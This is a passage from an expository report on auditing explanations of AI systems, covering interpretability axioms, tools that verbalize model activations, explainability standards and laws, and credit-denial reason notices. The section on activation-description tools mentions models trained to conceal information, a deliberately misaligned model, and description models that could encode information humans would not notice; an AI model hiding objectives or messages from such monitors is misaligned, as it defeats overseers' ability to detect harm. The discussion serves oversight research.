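A regulator could make results easier to compare by requiring every mechanistic interpretation to satisfy the same axioms, such as the four proposed by Palumbo and colleagues. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly correct, but that their methods had made their conclusions impossible to compare.

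The checks also take little effort to run, and fixed requirements would give developers less freedom to pick favourable tests. Lan and colleagues note that the choice of metric alone can reverse the ranking of a network's important components. Suppose a damaged network gives raw scores of 0 to the right answer, 0 to one wrong answer and 3 to another. Repairing component A lowers the first wrong answer's score to −3, while repairing component B raises the right answer's score to 2. A matters more if we measure the gap between the right answer and the first wrong one, because A widens it by 3 and B widens it by 2. But B matters more if we convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, because B raises the right answer's probability from 4.5 to 26 percent and A raises it only to 4.7 percent.

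The four axioms would not prevent all such choices, because they leave many settings to the analyst. Two developers could satisfy the same axioms with settings so different that their error rates would not be comparable. Many conflicting interpretations can also satisfy the axioms, as the exhaustive search of the XOR network suggests. And the axioms address only one of the four audit questions in the table. For example, a validated algorithm, even one with a very low error rate, is of no use to a refused applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help.

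A badly chosen set of axioms can also be impossible to satisfy. Lan and colleagues describe a common check for circuits, which requires that removing any single component make the circuit match the network less well. This is the strict form of minimality. If a regulator also required faithfulness and circuit completeness, there may be no circuit that meets all three requirements for a network with backup components.

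### A common core with declared settings

Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that researchers would revise as they learn more, rather than a definitive checklist. Their examples include testing on random data instead of hand-picked cases, reporting failures, confirming causes by intervention, and running the same method on a network with random weights. They cite a precedent from biology, MIAME, which sets the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it.

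The test on a random network is especially useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analyses seemed to detect responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper points out that attributions, and even causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. This test would have exposed the problem with the alignment maps that reached perfect accuracy on untrained language models. The paper also recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, which would stop a developer from presenting one interpretation as the only one possible.

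The core would also require developers to declare their settings, because readers cannot tell from an error rate alone whether the settings behind it were reasonable. In the 2-SAT study, for instance, the parser's error rate depended heavily on whether the order of symbols within a clause had to match.

A developer can declare a poor choice of settings, and developers who declare different settings will remain hard to compare. An auditor with access to the weights can reduce these problems by repeating the tests with other settings and with inputs the developer has never seen. Even then, the core would provide no way to choose between two XOR algorithms that both pass.

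This middle position seems better than either a full set of axioms or none, because it lets auditors catch some serious errors without claiming to settle every question. But the case for it rests more on the weaknesses of the alternatives than on any record of success. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

### Tools that put internal activity into words

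Auditors of the largest models may rarely receive the kind of interpretation that the four axioms were designed for. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team had found a complete account difficult and now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months. This is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a black-box auditor to read. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

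In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, auditors could start from neurons they understand, but they would still need to establish how the neurons work together, which is what the axioms test.

Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one such tool, which answers questions about a model's activations. The tool did better than other interpretability tools at uncovering information that researchers had set up models to conceal.

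The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

These two models resemble the abstraction and concretization maps of Palumbo and colleagues. An auditor could replace an activation with its reconstruction and check whether the network's final output stays the same, which comes close to testing component replaceability. But the tool describes each activation separately and provides no algorithm that leads from one description to the next, so the auditor cannot test any of the four axioms in full. The auditor could have another language model predict later descriptions from earlier ones, but the results would then also depend on that model's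 abilities.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the description was true. The two models could use a phrase to encode information that a human reader would never guess. The models are also far more flexible than a rotation, so the problem of unrestricted maps applies here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mention traits of the user, such as occupation, that can be inferred from the context. The network may have inferred the occupation, or the model that writes the descriptions may have inferred it from other information in the activation.

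An auditor can test individual claims in a description of an activation. If the description includes the claim that the situation is a test, the auditor can change the text to the opposite, reconstruct an activation from it and insert that activation into the network. If the network's behaviour then changes as predicted, including on new inputs, the claim has good causal support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude with independent methods, including changes to the prompts. They also report that AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

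Such tools provide much weaker evidence that a harmful objective is absent, because a short description cannot include everything in an activation, and an objective it omits may still affect what the model does.

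## What current standards and laws ask of explanations

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that a missed payment was the main reason, although its model does not use payment records. An auditor who can query the model could expose the error. Whether the bank has also broken a rule depends on which laws and standards apply to it, what they require, which criterion they name and who enforces them. A law or standard that names several criteria also needs a way to handle conflicts between them.

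### Two international documents

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". By this definition, a model can be explainable to its engineers but not to the people it refuses. The definition also seems to exclude the missed-payment letter, since nobody can learn the model's real reasons from a false one. It doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model.

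TS 6254 describes methods and gives guidance on where they apply, but it does not set a pass mark. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when it cannot yet reach agreement on a full standard. The introduction to TS 6254 offers companies a "non-exhaustive" list of approaches for complying with regulatory requirements, so the requirements must come from elsewhere.

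The clause on auditors must be short, because it shares a page with clauses on evaluators, data providers, the subjects of decisions, policy makers and regulators. The taxonomy of properties covers what an audience needs, such as the right depth for its expertise, and the form of the explanation, such as numbers, pictures or examples. It has no headings for faithfulness, stability or robustness. It has one for "completeness", but this is listed under the needs of the audience, so it probably does not mean that attributions sum to the model's output. A clause of about two pages covers how to evaluate explanations, and an annex covers concerns and limitations. The annex is "informative", which in ISO documents means that it contains no requirements, so even if it discusses conflicts between criteria, it cannot require anyone to resolve them in a particular way.

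A full international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), followed in November. It lists the kinds of information that people may need about a system, its models, its datasets and its social and environmental context. Under the standard, a system is transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it. An auditor can use the list to check whether a developer has disclosed, for example, which features a model extracts from its input, but a developer who fills in every item can still give a false account of a particular decision.

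The standard also defines "attestation" as a statement that someone has shown that "specified requirements" are met. To attest to the bank's letters, an auditor would first need a requirement such as "every reason given must be a feature that can change the score", which a list of topics does not supply. ISO/IEC adds that an attestation is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### NIST's principles

The US standards agency, NIST, came closer to a test in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, also known as IR 8312. The principles are:

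- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

The missed-payment letter meets the "explanation" principle, which does not require the reasons to be correct, and most applicants would understand the letter. It fails the "explanation accuracy" principle, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, so a bank can correctly refuse an applicant and still give a false reason.

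The report also notes that a detailed explanation may be accurate but too hard for some readers, while a short one may be clear but leave out much of what the system does. It therefore lets the amount of detail, and the way of measuring accuracy, depend on the audience and purpose. This is a sensible response to the theorems on description length. The principles do not include stability, so the report has no advice for a bank whose accurate reasons change whenever it retrains its model.

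Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. If one auditor measured accuracy by sufficiency and another by comprehensiveness, they could disagree about which of two rationales is better. NIST would not settle the dispute, because its principles are voluntary.

NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework (2023), also voluntary, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. NIST acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when making a system more interpretable reduces privacy, and recommends resolving such trade-offs openly, with a justification suited to the context. That advice could also apply to conflicts between criteria for explanations, but the framework does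 not discuss any. A companion document on generative AI (2024) suggests that developers apply and document methods such as gradient-based attributions and counterfactual prompts. It sets no minimum score for the results, so a developer can follow the suggestion and still produce an uninformative attribution.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, covers "high-risk" systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The supplier must make such a system transparent enough for the organization using it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A supplier whose model has no such function could argue that this item does not apply, but the general duty of transparency would remain. Article 14, on human oversight, requires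 that the people supervising the system be able to interpret its output correctly. The word "correctly" is the closest thing to a faithfulness requirement in either article, but it applies to the supervisor's interpretation rather than to attributions.

Article 86, unlike those two articles, gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision has legal effects or affects someone in a similarly significant way, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The missed-payment letter seems unlikely to satisfy this requirement, because a feature that the model ignores cannot be a main element of the model's contribution to the decision.

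The Act's "main elements" requirement is also modest, calling for something like a selected rationale for one decision. The Act provides no way to choose among rationales. If a lower debt ratio or a higher income would each have led to approval, the bank could mention only the one it prefers and argue that its explanation was clear, meaningful and true. The Act also has no rule for cases where criteria such as faithfulness and stability conflict, and the exceptions in Article 86 concern its relation to other laws.

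The EU's data protection regulation already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual explanation of this kind.

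The Act leaves much of the checking to companies. A supplier of credit-scoring software assesses its own compliance before selling the software, with no outside body involved. National authorities, usually the financial supervisor in the case of a bank, can investigate later, and people can complain to them. An authority can examine the documentation and datasets, but it can demand source code only if the code is necessary to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. This order of steps suits the missed-payment letter, which queries can expose, better than claims about a mechanism inside the network, which require the weights from the start to test.

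### European standards still in preparation

More exact criteria could come from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 is writing standards to support the Act. The European Commission, which requested the standards, says they cover ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Explanation is not a separate area, and requirements for it would most naturally fit under transparency or human oversight. Accuracy and robustness here refer to the AI system, so a standard could cover both without testing whether the system's explanations are faithful or change abruptly between similar inputs.

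These standards matter because they can give companies a presumption of conformity. If a company complies with a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A weak criterion would therefore make misleading explanations harder to challenge. For example, if a standard accepted any complete attribution as enough for deployers to interpret a score, an authority would have to prove that the attribution was misleading in the case at hand. If a standard's criteria were incompatible, no supplier could gain the presumption by following it, although suppliers could still try to show compliance in some other way because the standards are voluntary.

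CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced in October 2025 that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Under the new procedure, if a draft gets a positive result at public enquiry, the committee can skip the final vote and leave the comments it has received for the next version. A standard might therefore be published with two incompatible criteria even if someone pointed out the conflict during the enquiry.

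A published standard confers the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act. In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards to appear that year, but one finished in December would have no special legal effect until its review was over. ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO prepared together with JTC 21, is also a European standard, but that status alone does not confer the presumption.

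The delay has affected the law's timetable. Under the Act, most duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as credit scoring until supporting standards were ready, but no later than December 2, 2027.

### The White House accord

The newest of these texts, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerns the largest AI companies, not lenders. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on September 29, 2026. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

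The six AI companies that signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and a board committee will oversee everyone involved. The detailed summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists no commitment that mentions explanations or interpretability. A company could use interpretability tools to monitor alignment, as Anthropic already does, and an auditor would then have to judge whether the tools work. But the criterion is whether the controls are effective, and a company could meet it without explaining any output. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

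The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor who starts promptly may therefore have no agreed standard to apply for the first month, and will then apply one that the company wrote. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

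Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so would benefit from a requirement for accredited assessors, but the gap is real. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and other practitioners had tried to fill it by publishing an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators who are not owned by the AI companies, have no other significant business with them, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and are open about their methods and the access they had.

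These conditions would make a verdict on an explanation more credible, but they do not determine what the verdict should be. Two independent, qualified auditors can still disagree if one accepts any alignment map and the other accepts only rotations. Access may matter more in practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. If that access includes weights and activations, METR could test mechanistic interpretations in ways the accord does not require.

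Britain has also focused on the assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, of which independent third-party firms are a relatively small part. It plans how to build a trustworthy market and considers ways to improve the quality of outside assessments. The roadmap was a previous government's policy and does not set a pass-or-fail test for explanations.

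### Which texts could reject an explanation

| Text | Closest criterion for an explanation | Who checks | Provision for conflicting criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A given audience comprehends the reasons | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | At most guidance |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Stakeholders receive relevant information | An auditor applying requirements from elsewhere | No rule for explanations |
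| NIST IR 8312 | The explanation is accurate and understandable | Nobody | Detail may vary with the audience |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer can interpret the output | The supplier, then national authorities | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation is clear and meaningful | National authorities, after a complaint | None |
| White House accord | None; it concerns safeguards | An external auditor whom the company hires | None among the main commitments |

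Only Article 86 provides both a right to an explanation and an authority that could reject one. NIST's principle of explanation accuracy better describes what is wrong with the missed-payment letter, but NIST does not penalize banks that violate it. A letter that gives the wrong reasons can also violate American credit-notice rules, which are binding.

None of the texts could be used to certify that an explanation has passed a defined test. Such a test needs a stated claim, a way to measure whether the claim is true and a limit on the error, and none of the texts supplies all three. An authority or court could still reject a false statement about a feature, because the statement is wrong under any reasonable measure. The authority or court would have to use its own judgment in harder cases, such as two accurate letters that give different reasons.

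Article 86 suggests how to resolve one of the conflicts. It entitles people to an explanation of "the decision taken". One particular model contributed to that decision, so the bank should give the applicant reasons based on that model rather than a ranking averaged over many models.

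## Ways to write a standard when criteria conflict

Article 86 does not specify which of a model's reasons a bank should give when it can list only a few. American lenders have faced this choice since the 1970s. US rules govern part of it and leave the rest to whoever designs the explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Regulation B implements this duty, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets it in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and they must include every principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. No fixed number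 of reasons is required, but the CFPB says that more than four are unlikely to help.

In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo designed for choosing the reasons to give for denying credit. The bank picks an approved profile as the reference. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference in risk between the applicant and the reference among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Risk here means the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will not repay.

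The result depends on how the bank defines a factor. In a simulated example, the model gave one refused applicant an 86 percent chance of default. The largest shares of the difference went to the number of accounts overdue in the past year (31 percent) and the total amount overdue (29 percent), with the age of the credit history third. When the researchers grouped closely correlated measures, overdue accounts received 76 percent and credit history came second. A two-reason notice would mention credit history only if the bank had grouped the measures.

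### The choice of reference

Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the law can justify. They argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off, because the notice explains why the bank refused applicants instead of approving them and should also help them see where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation fits this argument. It compares each factor's score with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

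Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but illustrate their method with a much safer one, the 75th percentile of each factor, which gives a 1.6 percent chance of default. They compare it with an applicant who has a 29 percent chance, just above the bank's cut-off of 25 percent. About 93 percent of the difference in log-odds lies between the reference and the cut-off, where the bank would approve the loan anyway. The shares therefore mostly describe how the applicant differs from an excellent customer.

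Restricting the reference to people near the cut-off still leaves a choice of which people to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compared simulated refused applicants with people who had narrowly passed, selected either at random or for their similarity to the applicant, as measured by the model's decision trees. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 percent.

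In the most extreme case they found of one common type of change, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of their credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, the overdue account was by far the largest reason, and credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group also had an overdue account, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average, so credit use became the largest reason. Both comparisons are correct. The official interpretation seems closer to the random group, because it refers to the average for people who narrowly passed and does not mention similarity. However, its other example method uses the average for all applicants, so the text favours a reference near the cut-off but does not require one.

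### Factors that matter only together

The law is less helpful with joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (use of available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (overdue payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's formula splits the 4 equally, giving history and utilization 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilization would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

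Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if either the history or the utilization is bad. When both are bad, correcting either one alone changes nothing.

| Factor | Shapley share in both examples | Drop if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both faults | Drop if corrected alone, when either fault is enough |
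|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both examples, but an applicant must correct one fault in the first and two in the second to remove the penalty.

The official interpretation forbids lenders from omitting a principal reason but does not define "principal" for factors that act together. Its example methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard, which has no joint effects. The law's purposes do not settle the matter either. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, but the aim of helping applicants find errors favours naming the factors whose correction would matter most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using the Shapley ranking still has to justify it.

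A standards body could respond to such conflicts in at least seven ways. To compare them, suppose that the penalty applies only when both faults are present and that the bank refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference. The applicant is 9.5 above it. Correcting either the history or the utilization would lower this to 5.5 and win approval, but correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not. The cut-off is not part of the published example. Except where a source is named, the assessments below are inferred from this case and the theorems.

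### Requiring one criterion

The simplest standard has a single mandatory criterion. If some method can always meet that criterion, the standard cannot contain an incompatibility. A suitable criterion might be that the notice names a minimal sufficient set of factors, whose values guarantee the refusal regardless of the other factors. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) suggests formalizing the algorithms that compute logical explanations in a proof assistant, and predicts that certified explanations will be relevant in high-risk settings.

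If each factor can take only the applicant's bad value or the reference's good one, this applicant has two such sets. Both contain the short history and the high utilization, and the third member is either delinquency or inquiries. The notice would include the two factors that the Shapley notice leaves out. But the bank could choose either third reason, so the criterion does not guarantee a unique notice. The standard also would not guarantee any property it does not mention, such as stability under retraining.

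### Ranking the criteria

A standard could keep all the criteria and rank them to settle conflicts. The CFPB's interpretation already does this in places. Lenders must give the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, which puts accuracy ahead of clarity. A lender that automatically refuses someone because of a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy.

A standard can rank its criteria so that the higher one takes precedence when two conflict. For example, it could put recourse ahead of robustness, as Fokkema and colleagues recommend for people who want a different decision. The lower criteria then matter only when several explanations meet the higher ones equally well.

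The definition of the top criterion can therefore determine which factors a notice names. If a notice counts as accurate when it names only factors that raised the applicant's risk, every pair of the four factors qualifies. A second criterion, usefulness to the applicant, can then select a pair that includes history or utilization. If the most accurate notice is instead the one with the largest total Shapley share, delinquency and inquiries rank first with 5.5, and usefulness has no effect. A bank that writes its own definition of accuracy can choose the result in advance.

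### Allowing a margin

A tolerance gives the lower criteria more influence. The official interpretation has one but gives no number for it. It accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples.

Suppose a standard accepted any two-reason notice whose total Shapley share was within 0.5 of the highest. The bank could then name delinquency and utilization, whose shares total 5, and the applicant would learn of a factor that would be enough for approval if corrected. The bank could also keep its original notice, because a margin permits the more useful notice without requiring it.

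Tolerances work best when the criteria almost agree, as fairness criteria do when base rates are close. They can also make a short explanation acceptable despite a small error. They don't resolve the conflict over ranking interchangeable features. Under a tolerance, some people will receive less accurate explanations than they could have had, and lenders can use the full margin in their own favour every time. An auditor could check for this by seeing whether the errors across many notices are mostly in the same direction.

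### Reporting several results

A standard could instead require the bank to disclose the alternatives. This works when more than one explanation meets the criteria, and reporting ties also avoids the conflict over total rankings. This applicant's notice could list all four factors without exceeding the number described as helpful in the interpretation. It could also state that history and utilization tie.

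Listing every factor works here only because there are four. With twenty, the bank would again have to choose which ones to list, or send a list that few people would read. A lender could also hide an embarrassing reason among several harmless ones.

A standard could also allow lenders to report a combination of factors as one reason, such as "high utilization with a short credit history". Nair and colleagues group measures because they are correlated, but a bank could also group factors because they act together. The pair's Shapley value would then be 4, which would rank it first. The standard would need a rule for forming groups, since lenders could otherwise combine or separate factors to move a reason up or down the list.

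### Different criteria for different purposes

The reader of a notice may need only one of these results. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that no single explanation can serve everyone. A developer may want to know which features a hiring model uses in order to delete the rest, while a regulator wants to know whether the applicant's sex unduly affects the decision. A nonzero weight on sex helps the developer but doesn't answer the regulator's question, because the model may be using that feature to remove the influence of sex from other features.

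Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations* that international guidance for insurance supervisors likewise recommends giving auditors more technical detail than policyholders. Jessica Newman's related proposal, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, is that standards bodies should state explicitly what they are optimizing and why. She cites a study of 20 organizations in which explanations mostly served engineers and unclear objectives were a major obstacle.

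Setting separate criteria for each document can resolve conflicts between documents. The applicant's notice could then list the changes that would lead to approval without having to meet the criteria for the supervisor's report. However, separate explanations take more work to produce and check, and the bank could choose an explanation's purpose after seeing which criteria it met.

It does not resolve a conflict within one document that has several purposes. Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress intended credit notices both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve or correct their records. If an applicant's race had raised the risk score, the notice would have to reveal this to discourage discrimination, but a criterion based only on what applicants can change would leave it out.

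### Declaring and defending the choices

Shanklin and colleagues propose that anyone who evaluates an explanation state which faithfulness specification they used and why. When scores disagree, readers can then see which claim each score tests.

They demonstrate this by working out the specification implicit in the Wells Fargo procedure. A notice is scored by repeatedly replacing some of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, each time recording the drop in risk and the fraction of the notice's reasons that were among the replaced factors. The notice scores well if these two quantities are strongly correlated across many replacements, with the most weight on replacing very few factors or nearly all of them. Among notices of equal length, this score gives the same ranking as the total Shapley share.

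The bank would therefore have to defend its reference and its equal division of the joint effect. It might say that equal division prevents double counting, and a regulator could reply that applicants need to find errors. The specification doesn't determine who is right, but the regulator knows which choices to challenge.

The drawback is that two lenders may defend different specifications equally well, which makes their notices hard to compare. Regulators also need enough expertise to reject a bad justification. Lenders could compute the results first and write the justification afterwards, so the standard should require them to declare their choices in advance and in detail. Sudjianto and Burakov's results suggest that "applicants who narrowly passed" is too vague, because it allows two references that often produce different leading reasons.

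### Permitting only simple models

The last option is to restrict which models the standard allows. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If a bank's score were a sum of separate contributions from each factor, a factor's Shapley share would equal the effect of correcting it, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness would agree. The model could also be short enough to serve as its own exact explanation.

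Forbidding joint effects would remove the dispute over the credit notice, but it might harm applicants. If short history and high utilization are risky only together, a model that adds 2 for each would correctly add 4 for someone with both, but would wrongly penalize someone with just one.

Milder restrictions need not reduce a model's accuracy. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model's predicted risk should never fall when, for example, the number of overdue accounts rises. In their simulation, a network with such constraints ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for an unconstrained network. However, these constraints still allow features to have joint effects.

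People can also misread a simple model. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, one feature equals the target minus a second feature that is unrelated to the target. The best linear model recovers the target exactly by adding the two features, so it gives them equal weight. Someone reading the weights could conclude that the second feature predicts the target, but it only removes noise from the first. Such features are called suppressors. Age could be one in a model of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not age, because normal blood pressure changes with age.

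When features are correlated, a simple model's feature rankings can also change on retraining. A lender could hide complexity inside one input, for example by buying a score from another company and listing it as a single factor.

### Formalizing the problem first

Haufe and colleagues use suppressors to argue more broadly that researchers usually invent an explanation method and then look for uses, so nobody has defined what a correct answer would be. Deletion tests don't solve this, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so an attribution that highlights it looks faithful. Developers can also choose the score on which their own method does best. Existing frameworks for testing and certification, including a German pre-standard on explainability, are in their view too abstract to guide the use of explanations in a particular case.

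Under one six-step proposal, researchers would first find out what information people need and turn this into a formal problem. They would then design a method for that problem, analyse the method mathematically, and test it on data where the right answer is known. They would improve further qualities, such as robustness, only after these steps.

The credit case supports the second step. Suppose a standard required notices to list every factor whose correction alone would lead to approval. If the penalty applies only when history and utilization are both at fault, correcting either one leads to approval, so the notice must list both. If either fault is enough to trigger the penalty, no single correction brings the applicant below the cut-off, so the notice doesn't have to list either. A standards body that wrote down the definition would discover this gap before a bank could exploit it.

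Formalization does not settle which problem to solve. Haufe and colleagues suggest that, for many purposes, an attribution should give importance only to features statistically associated with the target. Suppressors fail this test. Under Regulation B, however, a lender must name the scored factors that were principal reasons for a refusal, including any suppressors. The proposed test would be wrong for that part of the notice, though it could help an applicant who wants to reduce their risk of default and not only improve their score. Haufe and colleagues accept that correctness depends on the use and that nobody can formally prove that a formalization captures what people wanted.

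Their approach of achieving correctness first and the further qualities later will not always work. They regard it as an open question whether a method can generally achieve both, but some definitions of correctness already rule this out. If correctness means always pointing to available recourse, Fokkema and colleagues' theorem shows that some models have no correct and robust attribution, so later improvements cannot add robustness.

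### Testing outcomes instead

Some critics would avoid these problems by dropping the requirement for explanation. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and is usually a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, which people should pursue directly in whatever way works best. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, relays one argument that tracing an input's path through a neural network no more justifies the network's output than describing a person's firing neurons justifies their opinion.

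Related ideas appear in medicine and finance. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses reliabilism, which bases trust in a medical model on its reliability, as a rival to explainable AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that financial regulators may need to accept less explainable models that perform better, if safeguards are adequate. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, regulators could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

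Krishnan's argument is strong when the concern is discrimination, because an examiner who can query the model does not need to rely on the bank's notices. But outcome tests have their own conflicts, since no score can satisfy every fairness criterion when base rates differ. They also lost some legal force in American lending when a 2026 rule removed the effects test, which concerned practices with unequal results, from Regulation B. The rule kept the duty to give notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

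Newman thinks explanations may be necessary for trust but are not enough without testing, independent audits and liability. Her example is a simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England partly based on their schools' past results. Learning how it worked led people to protest rather than trust it. The example also supports explanation, because the students could object to the use of school results only once they knew about it. Krishnan herself, as Pedeferri quotes her, does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

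Outcome tests are also a poor substitute for helping people correct their records. A bank's model could predict defaults well and treat every group alike while using a wrong credit utilization figure for one applicant. That applicant is the person most likely to recognize the error, but has little reason to look for it unless the notice mentions utilization.
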